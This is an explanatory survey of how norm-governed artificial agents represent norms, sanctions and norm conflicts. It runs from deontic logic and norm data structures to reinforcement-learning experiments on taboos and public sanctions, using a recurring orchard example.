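# How norm-governed artificial agents represent norms, sanctions and norm conflicts

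## What do norm, sanction and norm conflict mean for an artificial agent?

An artificial agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions. When several agents share a space, their actions interfere with one another's goals, so designers need a way to keep order. Human groups do this largely with norms. A norm is a shared standard that classes behaviour as required, forbidden or allowed, and that the group's members enforce. Computer scientists call a collection of agents whose behaviour depends on such standards a "normative multi-agent system".

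### Norms, conventions and sanctions

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm precisely enough to build from. A norm is an instruction to do, or not to do, some action A in some context C, and it exists when enough members of the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that the others follow it too. This demand distinguishes a norm from a widespread preference. Putting milk in coffee is a preference because nobody insists on it, whereas queuing for the coffee is a norm because people expect it of one another. Researchers dispute whether the members must also represent the norm mentally. A lone agent has no one to make demands of it, and *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) reserves the word "habit" for the regular behaviour that such an agent develops in response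 to its surroundings.

The basic kinds of norm are obligation, prohibition and permission. An obligation requires an action, such as knocking before entering a room. A prohibition forbids one, such as littering in a park, and a permission allows one, such as a passenger taking any free seat. The first two examples come from *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026), which tested language models on short stories about them. Following the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, Andrighetto and colleagues add that a complete norm of this sort specifies who is to act, what the action is, in which circumstances the norm applies, and whether it obliges, forbids or permits.

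Agents can violate norms. If a railway installs a gate that opens only for a valid ticket, nobody can ride without one, and the gate replaces the prohibition. Obligations cannot be replaced this way, because a gate can block an action but cannot make an autonomous agent perform one. Whoever wants the action performed has to offer an incentive or threaten a penalty.

*Technohybridism* (2026) sets the philosopher David Lewis's account of convention beside Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people keep up because each expects the others to keep it up, as with driving on the left. For Bicchieri, people prefer to follow a social norm provided that they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect them to follow it and may sanction them if they don't. A driver on the wrong side of the road risks a crash whether or not anybody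 disapproves, whereas a queue-jumper gets coffee sooner and loses out only if somebody objects.

That objection, such as sending the offender to the back of the queue, is a sanction, meaning a response by others to behaviour because it breaks or keeps a norm. Hollander and Wu (2011), in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, define sanctions as actions that punish deviant agents or reward conforming ones, so praise for using the litter bin is also a sanction. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm, because a community might maintain a norm without ever needing to punish anyone. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, by contrast, define a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions. The choice matters to a learner because a norm that nobody breaks produces no punishments to learn from. Every learning session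 in NormGym, a test in which a newcomer has to work out a hidden norm, therefore includes at least one other agent that breaks the norm.

An ordinary cost is a loss that has nothing to do with a norm, such as the hour a driver wastes in traffic. A sanction is easy to confuse with an ordinary cost when money changes hands. In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) distinguished a sanction, which punishes someone for doing what is forbidden, from a price, which someone pays for doing what is permitted. Cooter observed that many people treat a parking ticket as the price of a convenience and a fine for drunk driving as a mark of wrongdoing, though both require payment.

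A norm conflict is a situation in which an agent cannot comply with all the norms that apply to it. For example, a guest who has promised to be punctual may pass an injured stranger on the way to dinner and be unable to both help and arrive on time. Wanting to jump a queue does not create a norm conflict, because the agent can wait its turn without breaking any norm.

### Where the field came from

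Much of this vocabulary entered computer science through deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. According to Hollander and Wu, its close ties to legal theory made it popular for describing what artificial agents ought to do. Engineers then built working systems on the same idea. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes the "electronic institution", which combines a machine-readable list of roles and norms with software that admits agents and applies the sanctions.

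Social simulation was the other early source. Its practitioners program a population of simple agents and watch which behaviours spread. They have made little use of the logicians' work, according to *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022), because most of the logics address how one agent should choose its best action under a norm, whereas a simulated agent often has to react to what another agent has just done. Researchers from across the field met at seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2007, 2009 and 2012, and the last seminar produced the volume by Andrighetto and colleagues. The two traditions survive in the distinction that *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) draws between prescriptive approaches, in which someone writes the norms and imposes them on the agents, and emergent ones, in which norms arise from the agents' interactions.

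Machine learning research came later and mostly treated norms as emergent. In a 2023 model by Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues, norms arise from a bandwagon effect and bystanders punish violators. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) points out that such a process could in principle settle on quite arbitrary norms, and that another process, such as competition between groups, would have to eliminate the useless ones. Most recently, researchers have turned to language models. The practical reason, according to Chowdhury and colleagues, is that logic requires someone to translate each norm into formulas by hand, while a language model can work from ordinary text or pictures.

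### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The learner acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior, without being shown the right action. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns to each situation an action or probabilities over actions.

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, and a reward function that attaches a number to each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

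r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1. A small γ makes the agent short-sighted.

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, noted that a Markov decision process can treat other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. In a Markov game, every agent has its own set of actions and its own reward function, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all the agents do. Littman tested the framework on a two-player soccer game played on a grid of twenty squares. Two policies trained with ordinary single-agent learning won no games against opponents trained specifically to beat them. The single-agent method learns a fixed response to each situation, which an adaptive opponent can learn to block.

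Markov games are useful for studying norms because they contain other agents who can respond to what the learner does. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) uses this feature to restate, in Markov-game form, an older theory of how norms spread through a population. However, the reward in a Markov game is still only a number, with no label giving its cause.

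### A newcomer in the orchard

Suppose that several growers share an orchard divided into fields, and that a newcomer arrives whom nobody has told the local norms. It walks into one of the fields and loses 2 points. The field may be muddy, in which case the loss is an ordinary cost. Or a rival who wants the same apples has shoved the newcomer aside; that is competition, and again an ordinary cost, though this time another agent inflicted it. Or the growers have fined the newcomer for trespass, which is a sanction. (Had someone pushed it out simply to deter it from coming back, with no message that it had broken a rule, the push would be bare punishment.)

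The three cases can be mathematically identical. Each puts −2 in the reward function for the action "enter", and a learner that sees only its own reward will arrive at the same policy in all of them. That policy may be to enter despite the −2. If apples are worth 1 point each and the newcomer can pick one on each of the next three steps, then with γ = 0.9 entering is worth −2 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about +0.44, so the newcomer enters. With γ = 0.5 the total is about −1.1, and it stays out. Neither calculation represents trespass as forbidden, so the fine works on this learner as a price in Cooter's sense.

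The same difficulty arises when we watch the whole orchard instead of one agent. If every visitor walks around the field, the cause may be the ground, rivalry or a norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) gives real examples. Animals in a dry landscape all drink at the same water source because there is no other. Trading firms raced to cut the time their signals took between Chicago and New York, from 16 milliseconds to 13 with a new cable and then to 8.5 by microwave, because the fastest firm takes the profit. Each firm's speed hurt the others, but no firm could punish another for being fast. Among sharecroppers surveyed in more than 300 Indian villages, nearly everyone within a village divided the crop on the same terms, but the terms varied between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The environment may explain why people share a crop at all, but it does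 not determine the shares, which leaves room for a local norm.

Suppose the orchard has another norm, that whoever finds a dry field must water it. For most of the season, the newcomer can follow both this norm and the one against trespassing. Then it finds a dry field that belongs to someone else, with the tap inside the fence. It can't water the field without trespassing, so it has to break one of the two norms.

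In the example, the newcomer has three tasks. It has to recognise the norm by concluding that this group forbids trespass, beyond having found that it loses 2 points when it enters. It has to identify the sanction by attributing the loss to the growers' disapproval rather than to mud or rivalry. And it has to resolve the conflict at the dry field. The first two tasks depend on each other. To learn the norm from its own loss, the newcomer must already take the loss for a sanction, and the best reason to do that would be knowing the norm. Hollander and Wu include a related requirement in their description of a normative agent, which must infer the norms of others without confusing them with individual rules and constraints.

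Experiments often make it easier for an agent to tell a sanction from an ordinary loss. In Li and colleagues' test, the newcomer's reward is its task reward minus λω, where ω is 1 if it has just broken the hidden norm and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The newcomer also faces ordinary obstacles, since walls block its movement and it loses points for bumping into another agent. But it sees ω directly, for itself and every other agent, as a red X over the offender. It still has to work out which norm it broke, but not whether the loss was a sanction.

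### Two meanings of "enough"

Social reinforcement is reward or punishment that an agent receives from other agents in response to its behaviour. The claim that it is enough for learning a norm can mean that it produces compliant behaviour, so that a newcomer stays out of other growers' fields after being fined for entering them. The claim can also mean that reinforcement produces knowledge, so that the newcomer can state the rule, apply it to a field it has never seen, and tell that a third agent climbing the fence is trespassing.

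Malle and colleagues require more. They say an agent represents a norm only if it knows that others follow the instruction and demand it of one another, and complies only if it tries to follow the instruction for those reasons. A newcomer that stays out to save 2 points does what the growers want but does not comply in this sense. *Norm Internalisation in Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Neumann, 2010) takes a similar distinction from the human sciences, where regulation by norms differs from mere coercion because people internalise norms, or make them their own.

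Li and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can follow a norm without knowing it. For each norm, they trained a standard reinforcement learner from scratch over a million steps. On norms about which places an agent may enter, which closely resemble the rule against trespass, the better of two versions finished its task without a violation in 44.4% of test runs on the floor plan where it had trained, but in only 8.3% on a new floor plan under the same norm. Claude Opus 5, a language model that carried a written statement of its belief about the norm into the test, scored 69.4% on both. Some of the learner's drop probably comes from difficulty navigating an unfamiliar floor plan, so the results do not establish how much comes from failing to learn the norm. They do show that an agent's good behaviour in one place can be a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

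Knowing a norm does not guarantee that an agent will follow it either. When Li and colleagues explicitly told another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the norm, it reached 99.7% of its goals on the familiar floor plan but finished only 90.7% of runs without a violation.

*I Know I Should* notes that it is still unclear whether people become competent with norms through general-purpose learning or through dedicated mechanisms, so we cannot tell from the human case how much an artificial learner needs besides reward. We cannot tell from the learner's success alone either. A newcomer that avoids trespassing after a single fine may have inferred a great deal from that loss, or its designer may have programmed the rule in beforehand so that the fine only activated it.

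## How do designers write norms and sanctions into an agent?

The most direct way to give the newcomer the growers' norms is to store them in its memory before it arrives, so that it doesn't have to discover them. Its program checks events against the stored norms and determines how to respond.

### A norm as a data structure

A typical record of a norm has six fields: its type, its addressee (whoever it binds), the condition under which it applies, its content, a deadline and a sanction. The table below shows the orchard's two norms in this form, assuming the growers expect the watering by sunset and deduct 1 point for neglecting it.

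| Field | Trespass rule | Watering rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition | Obligation |
| Addressee | Anyone in the orchard | Whoever finds the field |
| Condition | The field belongs to someone else | The field is dry |
| Content | Being inside the field | Watering the field |
| Deadline | None | Sunset |
| Sanction | Fine of 2 points | Fine of 1 point |

An agent breaks the prohibition on trespassing as soon as it steps over the fence, but it breaks the watering rule only if it hasn't watered a dry field by the deadline. Without a deadline, it could put off watering forever and never commit a violation.

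*Social Power and Norms* (Lopez y Lopez, 2003) divides a norm into seven parts: goals, addressees, beneficiaries, context, exceptions, rewards and punishments. In the example of a council tax, the goal is to pay, the addressees are all people over 18, the beneficiary is the city council, full-time students are exempt, and the punishment is a fine of up to £100. The model has no separate part for deadlines, so the payment month, November, goes into the context. It has no part for the type of norm either, because it treats a prohibition as an obligation with a negated goal, such as not being in the field.

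The kinds of norm in this model differ in the consequences of keeping or breaking them. Obligations and prohibitions always carry punishments. Social commitments always carry rewards, as when one friend pays for the cinema and gets dinner in return. Social codes, such as giving elderly people priority for seats on a bus, carry neither. If the growers never punished anyone, "keep out of other people's fields" would therefore be a social code rather than a prohibition, even if they insisted on it firmly. Malle and colleagues would not need to reclassify the rule, because their definition leaves out sanctions.

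A designer can also write an exception as a separate norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses defeasible norms, which another norm can override in some circumstances. If the growers add a permission to enter any field that is on fire, the permission and the trespass rule together work as one prohibition that applies only when there is no fire.

Once a punishment is recorded, someone still needs the job of imposing it. Lopez y Lopez assigns the job with an enforcement norm, which takes effect when somebody violates the original norm and whose goals include the punishment. Its addressees are the "defenders" of the original norm. In the orchard, an enforcement norm might oblige the owner of a field to collect 2 points from each trespasser. Without an assigned enforcer, a trespasser might lose points several times because everybody could punish, or lose none because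 nobody had to. But an owner may neglect the duty, so another norm is needed to punish negligent owners, and so on without end. Lopez y Lopez lets whoever creates the norms decide where to stop. Zappia, Muzaffarov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Secondary Norm from Distributed Interaction of Autonomous Agents*, call norms about the aftermath of a violation "secondary norms", and consider them still hard to design for systems with no central authority.

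Defenders also have to keep track of which violations somebody has already punished or repaired. According to *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, a full specification must show this, and the paper's logic determines it by counting the violations and the responses so far and comparing the totals. For example, a newcomer that has trespassed twice and paid one fine still owes another.

### Blocking violations or responding to them

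Regimentation makes a violation impossible, as the railway's ticket gate does. Enforcement in the narrower sense leaves the violation possible and attaches a consequence to it. The growers could use regimentation by locking their fields, or enforcement by leaving them open and fining trespassers.

Designers can also enforce norms inside the agent. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods used in belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that store beliefs, goals and the plans they have committed to. The NoA architecture deletes every action that would break a norm the agent has adopted, and NBDI does the same with desires. With such a filter, an agent that had adopted a norm against entering a neighbour's field would never enter it, even to put out a fire, unless its designer had written in that exception.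 Later designs are less strict. An extended version of NoA marks the offending actions and lets the agent decide whether to take them, while Nu-BDI ranks the available plans and picks the one that violates the norms least.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that agents should be able to break norms. Designers can write constraints that fit every situation only for small, controlled environments. Elsewhere the right action is sometimes a violation, as when a robot guide dog refuses its user's command to go forward because a car is running the red light. They also warn that software makes violations easy to block, which tempts designers to regiment any human activity that moves online. Doing so can infringe people's rights. It also prevents designers from observing frequent disobedience, which may be a symptom of a bad norm. Slavkovik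 and colleagues reason from examples and have not built a system, so they do not show how often an agent that can break norms would do so appropriately.

### An agent that detects violations and chooses sanctions

If agents can violate norms, someone has to respond to the violations, and Yan and colleagues designed an agent to do this. Some earlier programming languages made the sanction a fixed part of the norm, and others treated it as another obligation. Yan and colleagues store norms and sanction rules as separate objects that refer to each other. The same violation can then bring different responses depending on the circumstances, and several norms can share a sanction.

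In their language, NPL(s), an obligation has the form

obligation(a, m, g, d)

where a is the agent, m a condition that must stay true for the obligation to remain in force, g the goal, and d the deadline. The obligation starts out active. If m becomes false it turns inactive. If the agent reaches g before d the obligation is fulfilled, and if d comes first it is unfulfilled. Any of these final states can trigger a sanction rule, so the language can also express rewards for compliance.

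Their example has two agents, Alice and Bob. An event gives Alice three seconds to reach a goal, and she misses the deadline. This triggers a sanction rule, which first checks whether she is in an emergency. She isn't, so the program records that she is to be fined 20. That record activates another norm, which multiplies the fine by a surcharge of 10 and gives Bob two seconds to collect 200 from her. If Bob fails, a further rule requires his removal from the system. The interpreter only records that a sanction is due, and an agent or the environment has to carry it out.

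Yan and colleagues use this language in a model of a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yoghurt or milk. A "unit agent" runs each filling station, and a "valve agent" estimates how fast the liquid flows and decides how long to keep the valve open. The unit agent keeps the norms and sanction rules in a store called De Jure, and the history of past sanctions and their effects in another called De Facto.

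1. An order arrives, and a norm obliges the unit agent to fill the bottle to a level between a stated minimum and maximum.
2. The unit agent's Detector compares the level in the finished bottle with that range.
3. If the level is wrong, the Evaluator works out by how much, and consults the valve agent's record. A poor record calls for an order to correct the flow estimate. Three violations in a row call for the valve's self-cleaning procedure, since residue may have clogged it.
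4. The Executor sends the chosen sanction to the valve agent, which adjusts its estimate or starts the cleaning.
5. The decision and its outcome go into De Facto, where the Evaluator can use them next time.

After five violations in a row, a higher-level "plant agent" can stop sending orders to the station or ask a person to repair it.

Unlike the newcomer, who had to puzzle over the lost 2 points, the valve agent receives each sanction as a message with explicit instructions. Most of these sanctions are closer to repairs than to punishments. Yan and colleagues assume that the agents carry out every sanction they receive, and they leave out two components of their model, a Controller that checks whether sanctions work and a Legislator that revises the rules. They have not yet tried the system in the real plant. The case study shows that the language can express such a scheme, but it does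 not measure whether the sanctions improve the filling.

### Two formal ways to tie a norm to its sanction

In the yoghurt plant the link between norm and sanction is a line of code. Logicians have tried to build the link into the meaning of obligation itself. According to *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, Herbert Bohnert suggested reading the command "do a" as short for "either you will do a or else s", where s is something unpleasant. Alan Ross Anderson turned this idea into a definition:

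O p = □(¬p → s)

Here O means "it is obligatory that", □ means "necessarily", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". If p stands for "the newcomer stays out of the field", the formula means that, necessarily, if the newcomer does not stay out, then s. Logicians call this a reduction because the right-hand side uses only the ordinary logic of necessity plus the constant s (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontic Logic*, 2006). Stig Kanger independently proposed an equivalent version, in which p is obligatory if meeting all normative demands necessarily involves p.

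The difficulty is deciding what s should stand for. In the orchard, if s means losing 2 points, then a muddy field that always takes away 2 points creates an obligation to stay out of the mud. If s means paying a fine, then one possible trespass that nobody notices makes the formula false, and the obligation not to trespass disappears. Anderson's early reading of s as something like liability to a sanction avoids both problems, because a trespasser is liable even if nobody notices, and walking through mud doesn't make an agent liable.

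That reading has its own problems. If "liable" means that others are permitted to punish the agent, the definition of obligation is circular, because it relies on permission, another normative idea. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that some obligations seem to give nobody the right to punish a violator. The reduction is still useful for proving what follows from what, but an agent cannot use it to tell a fine from mud, because whoever supplies s has already made that distinction.

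Anderson also needed an axiom, ¬□s, to ensure that a sanction is always avoidable. At the dry field with the tap inside the fence, the newcomer incurs s by trespassing if it waters the field and by neglecting its duty if it doesn't. Both obligations together would make s unavoidable, so the axiom has the awkward consequence that they can't both hold.

Political scientists arrived at the "or else" by another route. Crawford and Ostrom (1995), in *A Grammar of Institutions*, break the statements by which groups govern themselves into components. A complete statement gives the people it applies to, a word such as "must" or "may", an action or aim, the conditions, and an "or else". In the orchard:

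Visitors / must not / enter a field / that belongs to someone else, / or else they pay 2 points.

Crawford and Ostrom call a statement with all five components a rule. Without the "or else" it is a norm, and without the "must not" as well it is a shared strategy, such as "visitors do not enter fields that belong to someone else". We have used "norm" more broadly, to include their rules too. A shared strategy can arise without any "must", as when everyone walks around a wet field because of the mud.

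In this grammar, a consequence counts as an "or else" only if the group agreed on it beforehand and another norm or rule assigns someone to apply it, much as Lopez y Lopez's enforcement norms do. If growers scowl at trespassers without having agreed on that response, they have a norm in Crawford and Ostrom's sense but no rule. The grammar separates sanctions from other unpleasant consequences better than Anderson's formula does, but the distinction depends on how the penalty was established, which the penalised agent may not know.

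### Planning with a fine

An agent that knows a norm and its sanction still has to decide whether to comply. To model this decision, Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi (2014), in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, add norms to the Markov decision process. Their normative Markov decision process represents a norm as a list of four items, ⟨δ, X, E, σ⟩. Here δ is either "obligation" or "prohibition", X is the set of states in which the norm applies, E is the set of states within X that the norm requires or forbids, and σ is the sanction. An agent violates a prohibition by being in E, and an obligation by being in X but outside E. For the trespass rule, X could be every position in the orchard and E the positions inside other growers' fields.

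The sanction σ has two parts. One is a penalty, ρ. The other is a forced change of state, such as putting the newcomer back on the path. A further function, D, gives the probability that the enforcers detect a given violation in a given state. Agents of this type, according to Yan and colleagues' survey, compare the expected value of keeping a norm with that of breaking it, which brings in both the penalty and the chance of detection. The expected penalty is

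D × ρ

so a fine of 2 points that the growers impose on 90% of trespassers costs 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points on average.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the newcomer's three apples are worth about 2.44 points to it now. If the growers check only at entry and let a trespasser stay after sanctioning it, entering is worth 2.44 − 1.8, or about +0.64, so the newcomer enters. If they also remove every trespasser they catch, the newcomer gets the apples only in the 10% of cases when nobody notices. Entering is then worth 0.1 × 2.44 − 1.8, or about −1.56, so it stays out.

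For this planner, as for a learner that sees only its own reward, the fine has the same effect as mud that always takes away 1.8 points. The planner's memory still lists the field as forbidden, but its choice depends only on the expected loss. If the growers went away for the day and D fell to zero, the newcomer would walk in, even though the prohibition would still be in force.

Fagundes and colleagues mainly studied the enforcers' side of this bargain, in which enforcers who depend on fines need violations to continue. They simulated agents travelling along lanes, with a norm fixing the direction of travel in each, and varied the probability of detection from 1% to 13%, with higher detection costing the enforcers more. With ten agents on the lanes, income from fines exceeded the cost of enforcement by the most when the enforcers detected only 3% of violations. They caution that at that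 rate self-interested agents may cause so many coordination problems that the norms become useless.

Planners can use penalties and still keep the norms as explicit rules. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, attach penalty points to written rules and use a logic program to search for the plan with the lowest total. One test case is a self-driving car in an emergency. An earlier version of the system ranked emergency plans only by their number of steps, so it rated three plans as equally good: driving past pedestrians who were crossing, taking a no-entry street and then driving at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone, and taking the same street but driving at 45. In the new version, entering the street adds 3 points and speeding adds another 3, so the slower plan ranks above the faster one, with 3 points against 6. Tummala and Inclezan report better plans that avoid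 harmful actions across two test domains.

Driving past the pedestrians also carries a 3-point penalty, however, so it ties with the slower no-entry plan if the car meets no red light. Tummala and Inclezan mark that penalty for refinement and expect experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set the real values. Unlike a planner that works only with an expected loss, their program can list the rules a plan breaks and the points each one adds, so an engineer who dislikes the car's choice can find the rule responsible and change it.

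### What stored norms make possible

Agents can also pass explicit norms to one another and to people. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes teams of programmers and software agents that share norms written in a form both can read. One norm forbids agents from submitting code that leaks private data, another obliges them to scan for security flaws before submitting, and a third permits the team's lead agent to create new branches of the code. A monitor inside each agent checks the agent's goals and actions against these norms and immediately redacts the data if it finds a privacy violation.

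A stored norm also lets an agent break the norm knowingly and give a reason. Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four kinds of deliberate violation, each of which calls for its own response:

- A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time. This is direct disobedience, and the authorities should fine it.
- The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency. This is a justified exception, and they should waive the fine.
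- Activists openly post images for breast self-examination on a platform that bans them. This is civil disobedience, which the platform should punish but also log as a reason to reconsider the norm.
- A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter to the rich. This is trolling, which deserves a fine and no influence on reform.

The newcomer that enters a field for an expected gain of 0.64 points commits direct disobedience. It could not claim an exception based on that gain, because a justification has to refer to the norm and to a reason for setting it aside.

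All of these agents depend on somebody who already knows the norms and has written them down. In the lane simulation, Fagundes and colleagues' agents know every norm and every detection probability from the start. Yan and colleagues' agents read their norms from a file that a programmer has prepared, and the programmer must also have defined the terms the norms rely on, such as what counts as a correctly filled bottle. The newcomer in the orchard has no such file, so when the growers fine it, it has no stored norm to match with the loss of 2 points.

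## Can an agent learn a norm from rewards and punishments alone?

If the other growers respond to the newcomer's actions only by adding or taking away points, what it can store depends on how it learns. Some reinforcement learners store action values, which are estimates of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. Others store a policy, which gives the probability of choosing each action in each situation, and adjust those probabilities directly.

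A common method of the first kind, Q-learning, keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. After every action it applies the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward just received, γ the discount factor, s′ the next situation, and η a learning rate that sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Say the apples are out of season, so that entering a neighbour's field brings no benefit and nothing of interest happens afterwards. Both "enter" and "walk past" start at 0. With η = 0.1, the first fine of 2 points moves "enter" to −0.2, the second to −0.38 and the third to about −0.54. From the first fine onwards the newcomer walks past, except when it tries an action at random to see whether anything has changed.

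The newcomer has learned to avoid the punished act, but its table contains no rule. The entry would also be −0.54 if mud instead of fines had caused the losses. The table has no entries for other agents' actions, so the newcomer can't use it to recognize that another agent who climbs the fence is trespassing. If the growers stop collecting fines, each visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way back to zero.

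Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that turns an image of the surroundings into values or action probabilities. Similar images tend to produce similar outputs, so a learner that lost points in one field may also avoid similar-looking fields it has never visited.

### Conventions without punishment

*Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (Sen and Airiau, 2007) examined whether a population of reward learners could settle on one way of behaving. Earlier models had mostly let agents observe a large share of the interactions around them. Sen and Airiau made every interaction private, so each agent learned only from its own encounters with a series of randomly chosen partners.

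Their standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. In *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, by Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, two drivers who choose the same side get 4 points each, and two who choose different sides get −1 each. A driver sees what its partner did but can't recognise individuals, so it has to learn one way of driving for everybody. Random choices earn 1.5 points on average, and Mukherjee and colleagues count a norm as established when the population's average reaches 3.5. Even a fully settled population would average only about 3.5 when its agents choose at random one time in ten.

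In 50 runs of a simulation with 225 learning drivers on a grid, the population settled on driving on the left about as often as on the right. It settled faster when drivers met only their four nearest neighbours, because the same partners met again more often. One driver who always kept to the right did not change how quickly the population settled, but four did.

The learning method mattered more. In *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008), Q-learners needed about 100 rounds to agree, and agents that adjusted a policy directly needed about 1,000. Agents using "fictitious play", which keep an explicit record of other drivers' past choices and pick the best reply to them, were the slowest, at about 50,000 rounds.

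These populations learned a convention in Lewis's sense. Private reward is enough to teach it because a driver on the wrong side immediately loses points in the collision. By contrast, a trespasser in apple season gains from trespassing unless somebody punishes it, and punishing takes time and effort that a self-interested grower would rather spend picking apples.

### Taboos and silly rules

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave agents that learn from rewards an incentive to punish. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, forage for berries in a small two-dimensional world. Each has its own neural network and sees only the coloured pixels around it. They begin by moving at random, with no concept of a norm or a punishment.

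A berry is worth 4 points. One type is poisonous, and starting 100 steps after an agent eats it, every berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one caused the drop. Researchers call this a credit-assignment problem.

The agents can also fire a beam at one another, at a cost of 20 points to the shooter and 35 to the target. When some berries are taboo, an agent that eats one changes colour in the eyes of the others, though not in its own. Whoever hits this marked agent collects 35 points and so ends up 15 ahead. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

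- **No rules:** no berry is taboo, and punishing never pays.
- **Important rule:** the poisonous berry is taboo.
- **Silly rule:** the poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both taboo.

A silly rule is an enforced norm whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, like many rules about clothing. The term comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018).

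The agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of rules but never without rules, because a punishment soon after the meal is much easier to connect with the berry than an illness 100 steps later. After the early stages of learning, groups with rules also collected more total reward than groups without, even counting the reward lost through punishments.

The groups with the silly rule earned the most for a substantial part of training, even though they spent points punishing a harmless meal. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of rules and divided the training time into ten periods. The silly-rule populations were ahead in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth (p = 0.0005) and fifth (p = 0.003) remained significant after correction for ten comparisons.

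The payoffs help to explain the result. If p is the chance that somebody punishes the eater, the harmless taboo berry is worth

4 − 35p

points, which falls below zero once p passes about 11%. Early in training the agents aim badly and often fail to notice offenders, so p is low and there is little reason to comply. They first have to become competent punishers. Punishing takes the same skills whatever the offence: the agent spots the colour, gives chase and fires. Compliance has to be learned separately for each berry. A second taboo produces more offenders to practise on, the agents become better at punishing, and the taboo on the poisonous berry then becomes easier to learn as well.

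Differences between populations partly support this account. Under the important rule, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79). With the silly rule added, the correlation was weaker (r = −0.39) and not statistically significant. In an earlier simulation, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield found another possible benefit of silly rules, which gave members more evidence about whether their group enforced its rules.

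Köster and colleagues also tested what individual agents had learned. They copied agents at 20 points during training, turned off learning in the copies, and put each copy alone in a room with a single object for up to 30 steps. Agents from the silly-rule populations avoided both taboo berries, although no other agent was there to punish them. The planner that multiplies a fine by the probability of detection would have eaten the harmless berry. These agents probably avoided it because their networks had attached a low value to the sight of the berry, without learning to check whether another agent was watching.

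However, these agents can enforce and follow the rule without knowing it. An agent can punish perfectly if it has learned to shoot agents of a certain colour, and comply perfectly if it has learned to avoid two kinds of berry. The task does not require it to work out that the marked agent changed colour because it ate one of those berries. The agent also does not have to work out which taboo protects it from poison, because the punishment is the same for both.

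### The Classifier Norm Model

In the berry game, the experimenters decided what was taboo, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the group decides. The bandwagon effect mentioned earlier comes from this model. An act counts as a violation only if the group has punished similar acts before, and each agent learns to predict what the group will punish.

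Vinitsky and colleagues start from a Markov game and add public sanctions. An agent has a "sanctioning opportunity" whenever another agent is within range of its beam. The program records disapproval if the agent fires and approval if it doesn't. All agents then receive a record of every opportunity, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a database in which cars log every time one driver could have honked at another.

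The agent itself, which they call the Classifier Norm Model, is an ordinary deep reinforcement learner with two additions. The first is a classifier, a separate neural network that takes the potential punisher's view and outputs a probability Ψ that it will fire. The classifier learns by reducing its cross-entropy loss, which for a single event is

L = −[z log Ψ + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ)]

where z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't. With a prediction of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22 if the agent fires and about 1.61 if it holds back, so a confident mistake costs much more than a mildly wrong guess.

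The second addition is an internal reward for punishing as the group does. An agent that fires its beam receives

+α if Ψ ≥ 0.5

−β if Ψ < 0.5

and an agent that doesn't fire receives nothing. In the main experiments β was twice α. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, the values for one of the two games below, an agent that punishes when its classifier predicts 0.8 gains 0.2 points. If the prediction were 0.3, it would lose 0.4.

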